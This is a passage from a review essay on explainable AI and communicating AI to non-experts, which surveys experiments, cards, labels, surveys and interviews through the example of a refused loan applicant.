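| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The Navigator greatly improved tested understanding, which was very low without it. People with only the note answered 49.3% of the ten questions correctly for attributions and 40.1% for the curves, below the 60% they would have got by ticking "cannot tell" every time. People with the Navigator got 76.0% and 72.0%.

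The comparison probably makes the chatbots look slightly better than they are. Their users were told to explore what the chart could and could not show, and spent about six minutes longer on the study. They may just have become more willing to tick "cannot tell". However, people with the Navigator also got more of the answerable questions right, so they were not ticking it regardless of the question.

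The groups' ratings of how easy the chart was to understand did not differ significantly, so people who misread most of the questions found it about as easy as people who had learned its limits. Among those who saw attributions, people whose chatbot only explained the limits rated the chart as less detailed than people with no chatbot did, although both groups saw the same kind of chart. A bank that judged its explanations by customer ratings would have a reason to leave out warnings about their limits.

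### Accuracy and format

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much unfaithful explanations harm the people who rely on them. They asked 200 people to predict which of two classes an AI would assign to a jagged line. There was no real AI, and the class depended on whether the researchers had put a small peak or a small dip at a random place in the line, among many similar ups and downs. A coloured band marked the part of the line that supposedly mattered. For one group the band was in the right place, and for the others it overlapped with the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

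People with correct bands got 69% of their predictions right, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 63% at 85% overlap, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 54% and 53% at the two lowest levels, where most people were close to guessing, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of people with correct bands.

Many people struggled even with a perfectly correct explanation. Of the 51 people given one, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe what the AI based its decisions on. People's ratings of the explanations were weakly to moderately related to their results when the bands were correct, but in most cases almost unrelated when the bands were incorrect. People given a bad explanation are therefore unlikely to realise from their own sense of understanding that something is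 wrong. The task was deliberately abstract, so participants could not use common sense, which can sometimes help with a credit decision.

Researchers have also tried to improve the format of explanations. A counterfactual usually gives a single figure, but an interval counterfactual gives a range. For example, it could tell an applicant that an income £3,000 to £5,000 higher would have changed the bank's decision. This might give the applicant a better idea of how the bank decides. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats with feature attributions and with no explanation. Each of the 236 participants saw one of these four versions while estimating Dutch house prices with an AI's help.

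In Röber and colleagues' experiment, participants who could see the AI's prediction made better price estimates if they also had ranges than if they had no explanation. Those with ranges also chose the AI's estimate over their own more often when they later had to pick between the two. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and no group was significantly better than the others at predicting the AI's estimates, which is the more direct test of understanding. These results are more modest than Röber and colleagues' conclusion that they clearly show the superiority of ranges.

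Choosing the AI was usually sensible in this experiment, because its estimates tended to be better than the participants' own. The researchers did not vary its accuracy, so it is unclear whether people who were given ranges would have noticed a bad estimate. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would have. The effect on people's choices also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

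### Language models as explainers

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, gave a language model a simpler task than the Navigator's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received an explanation chart and some background on the system behind it, then wrote a short text to go beside the chart. The researchers showed 128 people seven charts, on subjects such as credit risk and bicycle rentals, once with the text and once without. After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the system and how far they trusted its prediction.

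Perceived understanding rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The effect sizes are 0.47 and 0.39, so the average gains were a little under half the typical variation in gains between people. The text helped people with little experience of such charts the most. Nearly all the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding.

The study did not test whether participants had understood anything, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have given them an illusion of understanding. The texts also did more than describe the charts, because the researchers had told the language model to end by explaining how the chart helps real users and to mention any improvements in accuracy. Beside a chart of a faulty circuit board, participants read that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%,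 which is a reason to trust the system but does not help anyone understand it.

A language model that describes a chart adds another source of error, because the chart may misrepresent the model it explains and the text may misrepresent the chart. The Navigator carries a similar risk, since its language model picked the right tool for 83 of the 100 questions its developers checked. The developers also tested what people learned from the Navigator and found a real improvement, although the ratings of ease barely reflected it. By contrast, the text beside the charts improved the ratings, but its effect on comprehension is unknown.

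### Evidence that people can check

Besides explaining its answer, a system can show how certain it is and which sources it used. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to consider eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. By design, half of its verdicts were wrong. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group got only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Everyone could open the two documents that the model had used. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

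Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. They reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. The researchers' records of what people opened are consistent with these self-reports, as 64% opened both documents for every claim.

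Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had a proper explanation. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less.

The experiment measured reliance rather than understanding of the model. Every group had the documents, so it can't show that they prevented over-reliance. Where the documents were placed probably mattered a good deal, too. Warren and colleagues put them one click away in the same window, and cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. People may also misjudge the documents they read. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability.

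For the loan applicant, the nearest equivalent is the file the bank used. She can check whether she missed a payment in March without knowing anything about the model. This would help her find an error in the data, but it would not reveal that the model underrates recent immigrants, because her file could be entirely correct.

### Feeling informed and being informed

These experiments suggest that making people feel informed is easier than informing them. The evidence comes mainly from Xuan and colleagues and Baer and colleagues, who alone compared how well people thought they understood with how well they did on a test. The other experiments are consistent with this finding, but their measures differ too much to compare the effects and estimate the gap between perceived and actual understanding.

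In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes explanations that seem coherent to people from those that are faithful or help people to do something. This distinction plausibly explains the gap between feeling informed and being informed. Fluent text or a tidy chart can make an applicant feel informed because it is coherent. To be informed about her own refusal, she also needs the explanation to be faithful and to answer her question, and she has to draw the right conclusion from it. Any of these steps can fail without making the explanation less pleasant to read.

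The gap can sometimes be avoided. People learned to predict the two-feature price model, and many people with correct bands learned to predict the simulated AI. In the Navigator experiment, people learned what they could not conclude from a chart. Most of these successes involved practice with feedback or a correction of the reader's own mistake, and a standard refusal letter provides neither. A bank could at least test its letter on a few dozen customers first, asking them what it means. Some questions should have "cannot tell" as the right answer, because ordinary comprehension questions would not have caught P1's mistake.

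### Paid volunteers and invented loans

Most participants came from websites where people do short tasks for money, and they were not typical of the public. In the experiment with jagged lines, all of them had a degree and 66 of the 200 had a technical background. All but three of the people estimating Dutch house prices had degrees too. Among those who read the language model's texts, 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least once a week, which is implausible for ordinary bank customers. Only 75 of those 128 people passed all the checks on attention and honesty, but their results were much the same as the whole group's.

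It is difficult to say which way this biases the findings. Educated people who often take part in studies may read charts better than the average refused applicant, but they have less reason to try. Participants in the house-price study received £1.50 for about 25 minutes, plus a chance of winning a £50 gift card. Someone who has just been refused a loan might reread the bank's letter and show it to someone else, or might be too upset to finish it. Most of the experiments also put participants in the position of a loan officer using the system's advice rather than the person it affects. Even in the credit experiment, the person refused was Alex, not the participant.

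The sessions lasted from about ten minutes to half an hour, and participants took the tests during the explanation or right after it. Nobody knows whether users of the Navigator would still recognise a chart's limits a month later, or whether a loan officer who sees 50 scores a day would learn when to doubt them or get used to agreeing. The applicant gets only one letter, so a short exposure is realistic for her, but twenty rounds of practice are not.

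A bank could settle some of these questions by randomly assigning different explanations to refused applicants and counting how many then corrected an error, won an appeal or got a loan on a second attempt. That would measure whether an explanation helped the people who received it, which none of these experiments could do because their decisions were invented.

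## Experiments on cards, labels and wording

The loan applicant would learn little about how the bank's model treats other people from even a perfect explanation of one refusal. To judge that, she needs a description of the whole system, including its purpose, the people it might harm, how often it makes mistakes and who is responsible for it. Most model cards leave out some of this, and developers seldom write them for lay readers. Researchers have tried shorter cards, plainer labels, comic strips and statements about who checked a system, and have tested some of these on people without technical training.

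### A short card against a full report

Organisations that use AI sometimes write an impact assessment, a report on how a system could help or harm people. These reports tend to be long and technical. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed one into a card. They first asked 12 people in three focus groups what the card should contain. Participants wanted to see quickly how safe a system was, and some wanted to know whom to contact if something went wrong.

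The top of the finished card gives the system's name and purpose, the organisation that runs it and the people subject to it. A coloured bar shows the system's risk level under the European Union's AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk. The middle lists the benefits and then the risks, each beside the measures meant to reduce it, with a grid that marks whom each one affects. It also lists the data the system collects and the accuracy of the models that use them. The bottom lists ways to report a problem, the address of the company responsible and any certificates. A code links to the full report.

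Bogucka and colleagues tested the card on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. The participants considered two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. They read the card for one system and a full report for the other. After each document, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system, either to thank them or to ask them to remove it, and gave their reasons.

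Two of the researchers then marked each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document its writer had used. An email got 1 if it could have been about any AI system. To get 5, it had to be specific, take a clear position and support it with varied arguments. Participants also rated each document on a standard usability questionnaire, which gives a score out of 100.

| | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Usability, report | Usability, card | Preferred the card |
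|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 49 | 63 | 70% |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 59 | 67 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58 | 69 | 58% |

All three groups wrote better emails with the card than with the report, and they finished faster. The public took an average of about five and a half minutes with the card and about six and a half with the report. Members of the public with the card even wrote better emails than compliance experts with the report.

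The marking scheme probably favoured the card, though. Participants earned credit for discussing risks and the measures against them, which the card sets side by side, so they could score well by copying a few lines. A participant with a good mark found relevant facts and used them to support a position, but may not have understood them. The public's average mark was 2.92, so their arguments could also have been much better.

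The researchers wrote the card themselves, about systems that nobody was trying to sell. A bank describing its own system could use the same clear layout and still not be candid. Some participants also found the card too simple, and one developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues accept that a card cannot replace a detailed report, especially for proving that a system complies with the law.

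The risk bar could also mislead people. The risk level depends on what a system is for, but readers may take the bar as a rating of how safe the system is, like the star rating one focus-group participant wanted. If two banks used AI for the same kind of lending decision, their cards would show the same level, even if one bank's model refused far more recent immigrants who would have repaid.

### Shorter documents and familiar labels

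Length alone seems to affect how people react to a model card. In 2023 Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of an AI model card. Bogucka and colleagues report that people found the longer versions less understandable, but that the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company might prefer to publish the long version for that reason, though slightly lower trust is a loss for readers only if the system deserved more.

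Other designers have borrowed formats that people know from shopping. AI Nutrition Facts uses the layout of a food label to show what kind of model a service runs on, what happens to customers' data, how long the company keeps it and whether a human oversees the system. The Open Ethics Label is inspired by energy labels. Such formats are quick to read and imply that readers can compare products. Shoppers can compare foods because manufacturers all measure sugar in grams, but AI developers seldom test their products in the same way, so the numbers on two similar-looking labels may not be comparable.

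Short documents can still be useful if they help people ask better questions. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) propose rewriting model cards in plain terms for policymakers. They accept that the plain description would be too thin for AI researchers, but think it gives officials enough to ask follow-up questions. This seems a realistic standard for a page that somebody reads in five minutes.

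The UK Statistics Authority's *Communicating with Non-Experts When Using Machine Learning Techniques to Ensure Transparency* is a guide for researchers, based on the questions different readers may have. It warns that publishing an algorithm is not enough to make research transparent. For the public, it suggests explaining what machine learning is, why the researchers used it, what its limitations are, whether the results could affect particular groups, and whether personal data are safe. For policymakers, the list starts with the main message for policy and includes whether the public would be comfortable with a decision based on the work. For statisticians, it includes questions about training data and how the model compares with others.

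The guide is sensible, but the UK Statistics Authority wrote it for research projects, so a bank would need to add to it. The public's list does not include how often the system is wrong about people or who can correct a decision, both of which a refused applicant would want to know.

### Plain names for right and wrong predictions

To find out how often a system is wrong, specialists usually start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts a model's correct and incorrect predictions. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, tested whether lay people could read one. They used records from COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. A prediction of "high risk" counts as positive, and each defendant falls into one of four boxes:

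| | Re-offended | Did not re-offend |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled high risk** | True positive | False positive |
| **Labelled low risk** | False negative | True negative |

The standard version of the table uses only the technical terms. All seven people in the first interviews had trouble with them, as did 98% of the 102 people in a survey. One person pointed out that a positive result from a doctor means something may be wrong, and could not tell whether "positive" here meant "high risk" or "re-offended".

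In the main experiment, 483 people answered 11 questions about how the tool had performed for two groups of defendants, with a bonus for correct answers. Those given the standard table got 6.65 right on average. Another group saw the same table with ordinary descriptions, such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended", in place of the technical terms, and got 8.18 right. This group also found the table easier to understand, rating it 5.12 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.91 for the standard table.

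Three questions directly about fairness asked how likely each group's members were to be labelled high risk if they were not going to re-offend, and which group was worse off. People given the technical terms averaged 1.27 correct answers out of 3, and people given the plain words averaged 1.74. Plain words made no significant difference on four other questions, which asked people to compare the groups and work out percentages. Many participants could find the right number in the table but struggled to draw a conclusion from it.

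Shen and colleagues also tried three kinds of diagram with the plain words. Only the flow chart, which had arrows from each prediction to what actually happened, significantly raised the overall score, adding a further 0.73. People did not find it easier to understand than the table, perhaps because they were less used to it.

### Failures told as comic strips

Tables and cards require fairly good reading skills, which some of the people most affected by AI systems lack. One US county uses an algorithm to decide which homeless people get priority for housing. It predicts how likely each applicant is, if they remain homeless over the next year, to make more than four emergency room visits, to have a publicly funded hospital stay for mental illness, and to go to jail.

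*AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) explained the algorithm's failings in comic strips. It adapted a method from *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), which used partly completed comics to get design ideas from people with varied reading skills and experience of technology. Two people who work with the local homeless community helped write the new strips and collected 45 accounts of how the algorithm had harmed someone. The team sorted these into seven kinds of failure and invented a story for each, partly to protect the people involved.

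A specialist would call one of these failures a problematic proxy, meaning the algorithm measures something that only roughly stands for what matters. In the comic, a homeless person called Charlie avoids mental health services because of past violence in institutions. The algorithm uses hospital stays to measure need, so Charlie gets a low score. The four-panel strip ends with a question about what could be done to help.

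The researchers discussed the strips with 11 people who had been homeless, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. Several participants recognised the failures from their own lives. One had come from another county and blamed his low score on the lack of local records about him. A service provider suggested adding records from medical teams who treat people on the street, since many homeless people distrust hospitals. Others thought the county needed more shelters rather than a better algorithm, and one advocate objected to the assumption that an algorithm improves every process.

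These are good suggestions, and the one about street medicine shows a sound understanding of the problem with the proxy. But the study had no comparison group and no test of understanding, and many participants had dealt with the algorithm for years, so they may have understood its failings before they saw the comics. The clearest benefit was that people with little technical training discussed a technical fault in detail and proposed fixes. None of the experiments with charts asked anyone to do this. Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI* describes a wider project with social service organisations in which researchers have since used the cards.

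A comic about a failure does not show how common the failure is. Charlie's story would be just as moving if the algorithm misjudged one applicant in a thousand or one in three, so an official deciding whether to keep the algorithm would also need to know its error rate.

### Explaining who checked the system

Most people board planes without knowing how they fly, because they trust the organisations that license pilots and inspect aircraft. *Social Explainability of AI*, by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, applies this idea from the sociologist Anthony Giddens to AI. A social explanation covers who built a system, who checked it and who is accountable for it, rather than how it computes.

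The experiment used online advertisements, which are familiar to most people and carry little risk. Each of the 350 UK participants saw several ads with explanations. The technical explanation listed five factors with percentages, such as 20% for interest in similar ads. Some social explanations said that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had certified the system. Others were promises to delete the data after 24 hours or not to pass them on. Some social explanations also included one simple technical fact, that the ad appeared because of an earlier search. Participants then rated from 0 to 5 how confident they were in the system and how much they liked using it to make decisions.

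The best explanation depended on how people rated their own digital skills:

- People with the lowest skills trusted the system least when they got the technical explanation, and more when they got a social one.
- For people in the middle group, the type of explanation made little difference.
- People with the highest skills trusted the system most when they got the technical explanation.

Social explanations that included the fact about the earlier search earned more trust overall than purely social ones. Kroeger and colleagues therefore suggest giving everyone the social part and letting them choose how much technical detail to add.

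The differences were fairly small, and average trust was only 2.32 out of 5. Even the lowest group described their skills as "satisfactory", and everyone could complete an online survey, so the study did not reach people with very poor digital skills.

More seriously, the study measured trust rather than understanding. The ads were not tailored to the people who saw them, so the reassurances gained people's trust even though there was no working system to explain. Any company can write "we value your right to privacy". Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and that explanations can persuade people who would be more doubtful if they understood how the system worked.

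Social explanations are useful when the reader can check them. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a named auditor tested its model for unfair treatment in March, where to find the results, and who handles complaints and can correct mistakes. She can confirm this with a phone call, but she can't check a feature attribution. The explanation still depends on the auditor having actually tested the model, with enough access to find problems.

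### What people already believe about AI

Readers bring their own ideas about AI to any card or letter. The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit organisation that studies how people think about social issues, looked into these ideas for Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*. Its researchers held two-hour interviews with 25 members of the American public, focusing on systems that make predictions in policing, child welfare and health care. They identified five obstacles to understanding and suggested a response to each:

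| What people tended to think | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|
| AI means any impressive new device | Say which technology is involved, and include familiar examples such as search engines |
| AI can see what will happen | Compare its predictions to a weather forecast and use words like "could" |
| AI is there to replace people | Show where people design it, use it and interpret its results |
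| Any harm comes from a glitch | Show how the data and design cause the harm, and avoid talk of "mistakes" |
| Any harm comes from people with bad intentions | Describe specific rules for designers, data and users, and how they would protect people |

The belief in glitches matters most for explaining unfairness. Participants knew that AI could go wrong, but regarded this as an exception. They also thought that accurate data would lead to acceptable results. Conklin and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which can accurately show whom the police arrested and still reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. The bank's records could have a similar flaw. If its loan officers used to turn away most recent immigrants, the records would be correct but would contain little information about how well recent immigrants repay loans.

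The researchers also advise starting with the social problem and then explaining how AI contributes to it. A reporter, for example, would begin with families who cannot get a loan and then introduce the scoring model. The researchers warn against opening with a false belief and then correcting it, because people tend to remember what they hear first.

This advice is plausible, but it came from interviews about how people think, not from a comparison of different wordings. In an October 2021 interview, Response-ability.tech's *Nat Kendall-Taylor* (2021), the institute's chief executive said its framing experiments were still to come. The research interviews also took place before ChatGPT, when people thought of Alexa and fitness trackers as typical AI. Many would probably now think of chatbots first. The belief that technology is objective may have changed less, though that would need checking.

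The institute wrote its advice for campaigners who want to win support for policies, but a bank or a regulator has a duty to inform people even if they then reach an inconvenient conclusion. Similarly, in *Science Communications for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hudson and Franklin (2023) think framing should direct people's attention to what is relevant to their lives without biasing their judgement.

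Hudson and Franklin also criticise the assumption that the public lacks only facts, which experts should supply. They cite research on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, in which people's values affected their opinions more than facts about the technology did. An applicant who understands the bank's card perfectly may therefore still object to automated lending. The card would not have failed, because it is meant to explain what the system does, and she can decide whether she approves.

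### A sentence about error rates, rewritten

Suppose the technical report on the bank's model contains this sentence: "At the selected threshold, the false positive rate is 20% for recent immigrants and 10% for other applicants." Here, "positive" means the model predicts that the person will not repay, so a false positive is someone the model would refuse but who would have repaid.

Most applicants would understand it better in natural frequencies, which are counts of people out of a stated group. Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier research which found that "3 out of 10" is easier than "30%" for people who are not confident with numbers. To write the counts, the bank also has to know how many people in each group repaid. These figures are invented:

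| Out of every 100 past borrowers | Recent immigrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 90 | 90 |
| Repaid, but the model would have refused them | 18 | 9 |
| Did not repay, and the model would have refused them | 8 | 8 |
| Total the model would have refused | 26 | 17 |

The bank could then write to an applicant who had recently immigrated:

> A computer system scored your application. We tested it on people we had already lent to. Out of every 100 recent immigrants, 90 repaid their loans, but the system would have refused 18 of those 90. Out of every 100 other customers, 90 repaid, and the system would have refused 9 of those 90. So among people who would repay, the system is twice as likely to refuse recent immigrants as other customers. It learned from our past loans, few of which went to recent immigrants. Out of every 26 recent immigrants the system would have refused, 18 did repay.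 We do not know whether you would have. The numbers may be different for people we turned down, because we never saw whether they would repay. You can ask our lending manager, whose name and number are below, to have someone reconsider your application without seeing the score.

The third paragraph is there to prevent a serious misunderstanding of the technical sentence. The "20%" is the share of good borrowers whom the model would refuse, but a reader may think it means that one refusal in five is wrong. Someone who has already been refused needs to know the share of refusals that are wrong, which is 18 out of 26, or about seven in ten. If she thought it was one in five, she might not bother to appeal.

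The letter is much longer than the original sentence. The bank could shorten the description of the test, but should keep the comparison between groups, the uncertainty and the contact details.

Before sending the letter, the bank could test it on readers with two questions adapted from Shen and colleagues. Out of 90 recent immigrants who repaid, how many would the system have refused? Out of 26 it would have refused, how many repaid? Both answers are 18, so the bank should ask for fractions or percentages. If a reader gives the same percentage for both, they have missed the difference and the letter needs more work.

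## Surveys, interviews and citizens' juries

The bank can test whether applicants understand its letter, but it can't learn from that test whether the letter covers what they wanted to know. Researchers have asked users, officials and members of the public what they want to know about AI. They have also asked developers how they explain their work and whom they consult.

### What users want and what they can find

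*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that produce text or images. The respondents were 250 users, 94 builders, who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers, who work on AI regulation or advise on it. They rated the importance of 13 transparency features from 1 to 5, and said whether a tool they had recently or regularly used offered each one. Users might come across six of these features while using a tool, including sources for an answer, a statement of confidence and a plain-language explanation. The other seven concern how the company runs the system, and include independent audits, information about training data and a way to challenge a harmful answer.

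Smith and colleagues gave each feature a gap score, which is its importance minus its availability. Importance is the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Availability is the percentage who answered yes, out of those who answered yes or no. Suppose a group gives confidence statements an average rating of 4.2, which converts to 80. If 30 people say their tool provides them, 30 say it does not and 10 don't know, availability is 50% and the gap is 30.

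| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of system cards or have used them | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Gap for confidence statements | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Average gap, according to the main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap, according to the note under a chart | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |

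Users, policymakers and builders differ mainly in what they think is available. Average importance was between 82 and 84 in every group, while average availability was 47% for users, 60% for policymakers and 65% for builders. The paper gives slightly different averages in two places, but in both, the gap between importance and availability is largest for users and smallest for builders.

The size of a gap is hard to interpret because it is calculated by subtracting a percentage of people from a rating. A gap of 35 does not mean that 35% of needs are unmet, nor would a gap of zero mean that everyone had what they wanted. Answers to the direct question about needs are easier to understand, and they also show users well behind the other two groups.

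Availability here means what people noticed. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of users said their tool provided information about privacy. Smith and colleagues think builders are better at finding and interpreting it, which is plausible, but the two groups may also have had different tools in mind. The score also excludes everyone who answered "don't know", which was 121 people for audits and 97 for public documentation. A non-specialist who doesn't know whether a document exists is hardly better off than one who knows it doesn't, so the scores may understate the problem.

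Most users in this survey did not know of system cards, and most did not know of model cards. Users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. Better cards would therefore reach most non-specialists only through intermediaries such as journalists.

All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI. Builders were more likely than users to prioritize understanding how a system works. Users' preferences also depended on the task. For a question about where the Magnetic North Pole is, 12% of users put a statement of the tool's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% for a question about what might cause a four-hour headache. Someone with a headache has good reason to want to know when to see a doctor instead of relying on a chatbot.

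The survey can't show that these features would help. In the sample explanation for the headache scenario, the chatbot said it had reviewed medical articles and health websites, and in the sample confidence statement it gave a figure of 96%. A chatbot can write either sentence whether or not it is true, so in this form the features users are asking for might mislead them.

The sample also has limitations. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their professional networks. The main text and an appendix differ on which source supplied most of the builders. The appendix also mentions four respondents outside the three groups, who would bring the total to 404. The survey covered 27 countries, but 36% of respondents lived in the United States and 32% in South Africa. Only 114 respondents had no coding experience,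 so more than half of the 250 users must have had some. The gap could well be larger for people like the loan applicant.

### Explanation or accuracy in a national survey

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is a better guide to the views of a whole country. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. The respondents came from a panel of randomly selected people, and 62% of those invited took part.

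The survey told participants that organisations often use AI to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human could, but that it may not always be possible to explain how the AI reached a decision. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% thought a decision should always come with an explanation. The 62% appears to include the 37% who wanted humans to make these decisions. People aged 18 to 34 were more flexible, most often answering that AI should sometimes give an explanation even if this reduces accuracy.

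When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, more people chose laws and regulation (72%) and a way to appeal (65%) than information about how a system had reached a decision about them (61%). They could choose as many options as they liked.

The survey also asked about tools that predict whether someone will repay a loan. Only 24% of people had heard of them. While 44% thought such a tool would be less likely to discriminate, 59% worried that it would not take account of individual differences, and 54% worried about a lack of transparency. Fewer people (41%) worried about transparency in AI that looks for cancer in scans.

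These are mostly first reactions, because three-quarters of participants had not known the loan tools existed. The general question about accuracy also did not specify how much accuracy would be lost in exchange for an explanation. Someone might accept one extra mistake in a thousand to get an explanation, but not one in ten.

### Learning about AI from the news

Cheung and Ho, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, surveyed 1,002 people about pilotless passenger drones. In *Explainable AI and trust* (2025), they report that people who paid more attention to AI in the news tended to find the technology more explainable, and those who found it more explainable tended to trust it more. Of the three kinds of trust in the survey, only trust in the drones' performance was linked to support for them.

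Cheung and Ho conclude that the public got this sense of explainability from the news. However, their method, structural equation modelling, estimates the strength of causal links that the researchers assume in advance, and a good fit does not prove that those assumptions are correct. People who already feel that they understand AI may read more about it. An interest in technology could also lead people both to follow the news and to feel that they understand AI.

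Even if the news did make people feel they understood the AI better, it might not have informed anyone. In a summary of the research, Cheung and Ho write that people "felt they understood the AI better", which describes perceived understanding. They add that this feeling can develop before a technology is introduced, so it need not come from experience of the system. In the experiments with charts and jagged lines, people's sense of understanding was often a poor guide to their test results. To find out whether news informs people, researchers would need to run a similar experiment with articles.

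News can also spread hype. *Communicating AI* summarises a December 2019 workshop held by the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, and NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Researchers and journalists discussed how scientists could improve public conversations about AI when companies, universities and governments all have reasons to exaggerate. They advised explaining the basic concepts first, avoiding jargon and misleading words, giving reporters accessible background, and remembering that audiences have expertise of their own. The advice is sensible, and the basics are certainly needed, as only 9% of people in a 2016 Royal Society survey had heard of machine learning. But it came from a discussion and still needs testing on readers.

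### How developers explain their work to colleagues

Explaining a model to colleagues is difficult, even though developers have more time for it than a bank has to explain a refusal to an applicant, and the colleagues can ask questions. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) draws on ten interview sessions with three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM, who built AI systems for other teams in the company. It also examines slides and other documents they had used to explain their work.

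The interviewees described problems with knowledge, trust and expectations. Their colleagues often misread a model's results because they did not know how it worked. Some users would not accept a model's predictions until the developers persuaded them the predictions made sense. One team was used to written rules, so its members would point to a single factor and insist that it should always produce a match. The consultant struggled to convince people that nothing had gone wrong when further work on a model failed to improve it.

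He once spent two to three days making three slides about precision and recall. In the loan case, precision is the share of people labelled as likely defaulters who would default, and recall is the share of all defaulters whom the model identifies. His colleagues learned what the terms meant but still could not relate them to their business. Many people in the experiment on confusion matrices had the same difficulty.

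The interviewees had more success with examples their colleagues already cared about. Their slides usually made one point each, and they put answers to recurring questions in a shared document. They also had to learn from the other teams, who understood the business and its data much better.

The four interviewees came from one department and can't represent the whole industry. Piorkowski and colleagues did not interview the people to whom the interviewees explained things, so the interviewees' impressions of what those people understood may be wrong. Still, if trained staff found precision and recall hard to apply after a presentation on the subject, a bank should not expect one sentence in a letter to be enough for an applicant.

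Most policymakers in the survey by Smith and colleagues already knew of model cards, so telling them that the cards exist would achieve little. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, examined what people in law and civil society saw as the barriers to using such documents for their own goals. They point out that model cards and similar documents were meant to guide and record development inside technology companies, but are becoming central to compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. A record that helps developers remember how they tested a model may not show regulators whether the company broke a rule, or show campaigners whom the model harmed.

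### Who gets asked during development

Developers could ask these outsiders what they need while there is still time to change the system. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice on doing this with what happens in companies. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the United Nations and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 people who develop AI, asking most of the questions about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them.

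In the survey, 28% of developers said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in its development. This means that at least about six in seven of the developers whose systems affected the public had not involved it. Another neglected group is people who are affected by a system but do not use it, such as the loan applicant. 
While 32% of developers said that their system affected such people, 11% had involved them.

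Commercial reasons for consulting people were much more common than ethical ones. Developers consulted people to understand their needs (58%) and to make the system easier to use (48%), but only 11% did so to give affected people a say. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which usually happen after the company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its intended users or other affected people. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

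The real situation may be worse, because the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people interested in it. But most participants were men in the UK, and practice may differ elsewhere.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), another interview study, attributes much of the problem to the conditions developers work in. Its interviewees called for more regulation, better ways for people to consent to the use of their data, and more responsible technology companies. It concludes that the ideal of participation is currently structurally unachievable. That seems too pessimistic for a bank, which could meet a dozen rejected applicants next month. But the bank has little commercial reason to do so, since they bring in no money.

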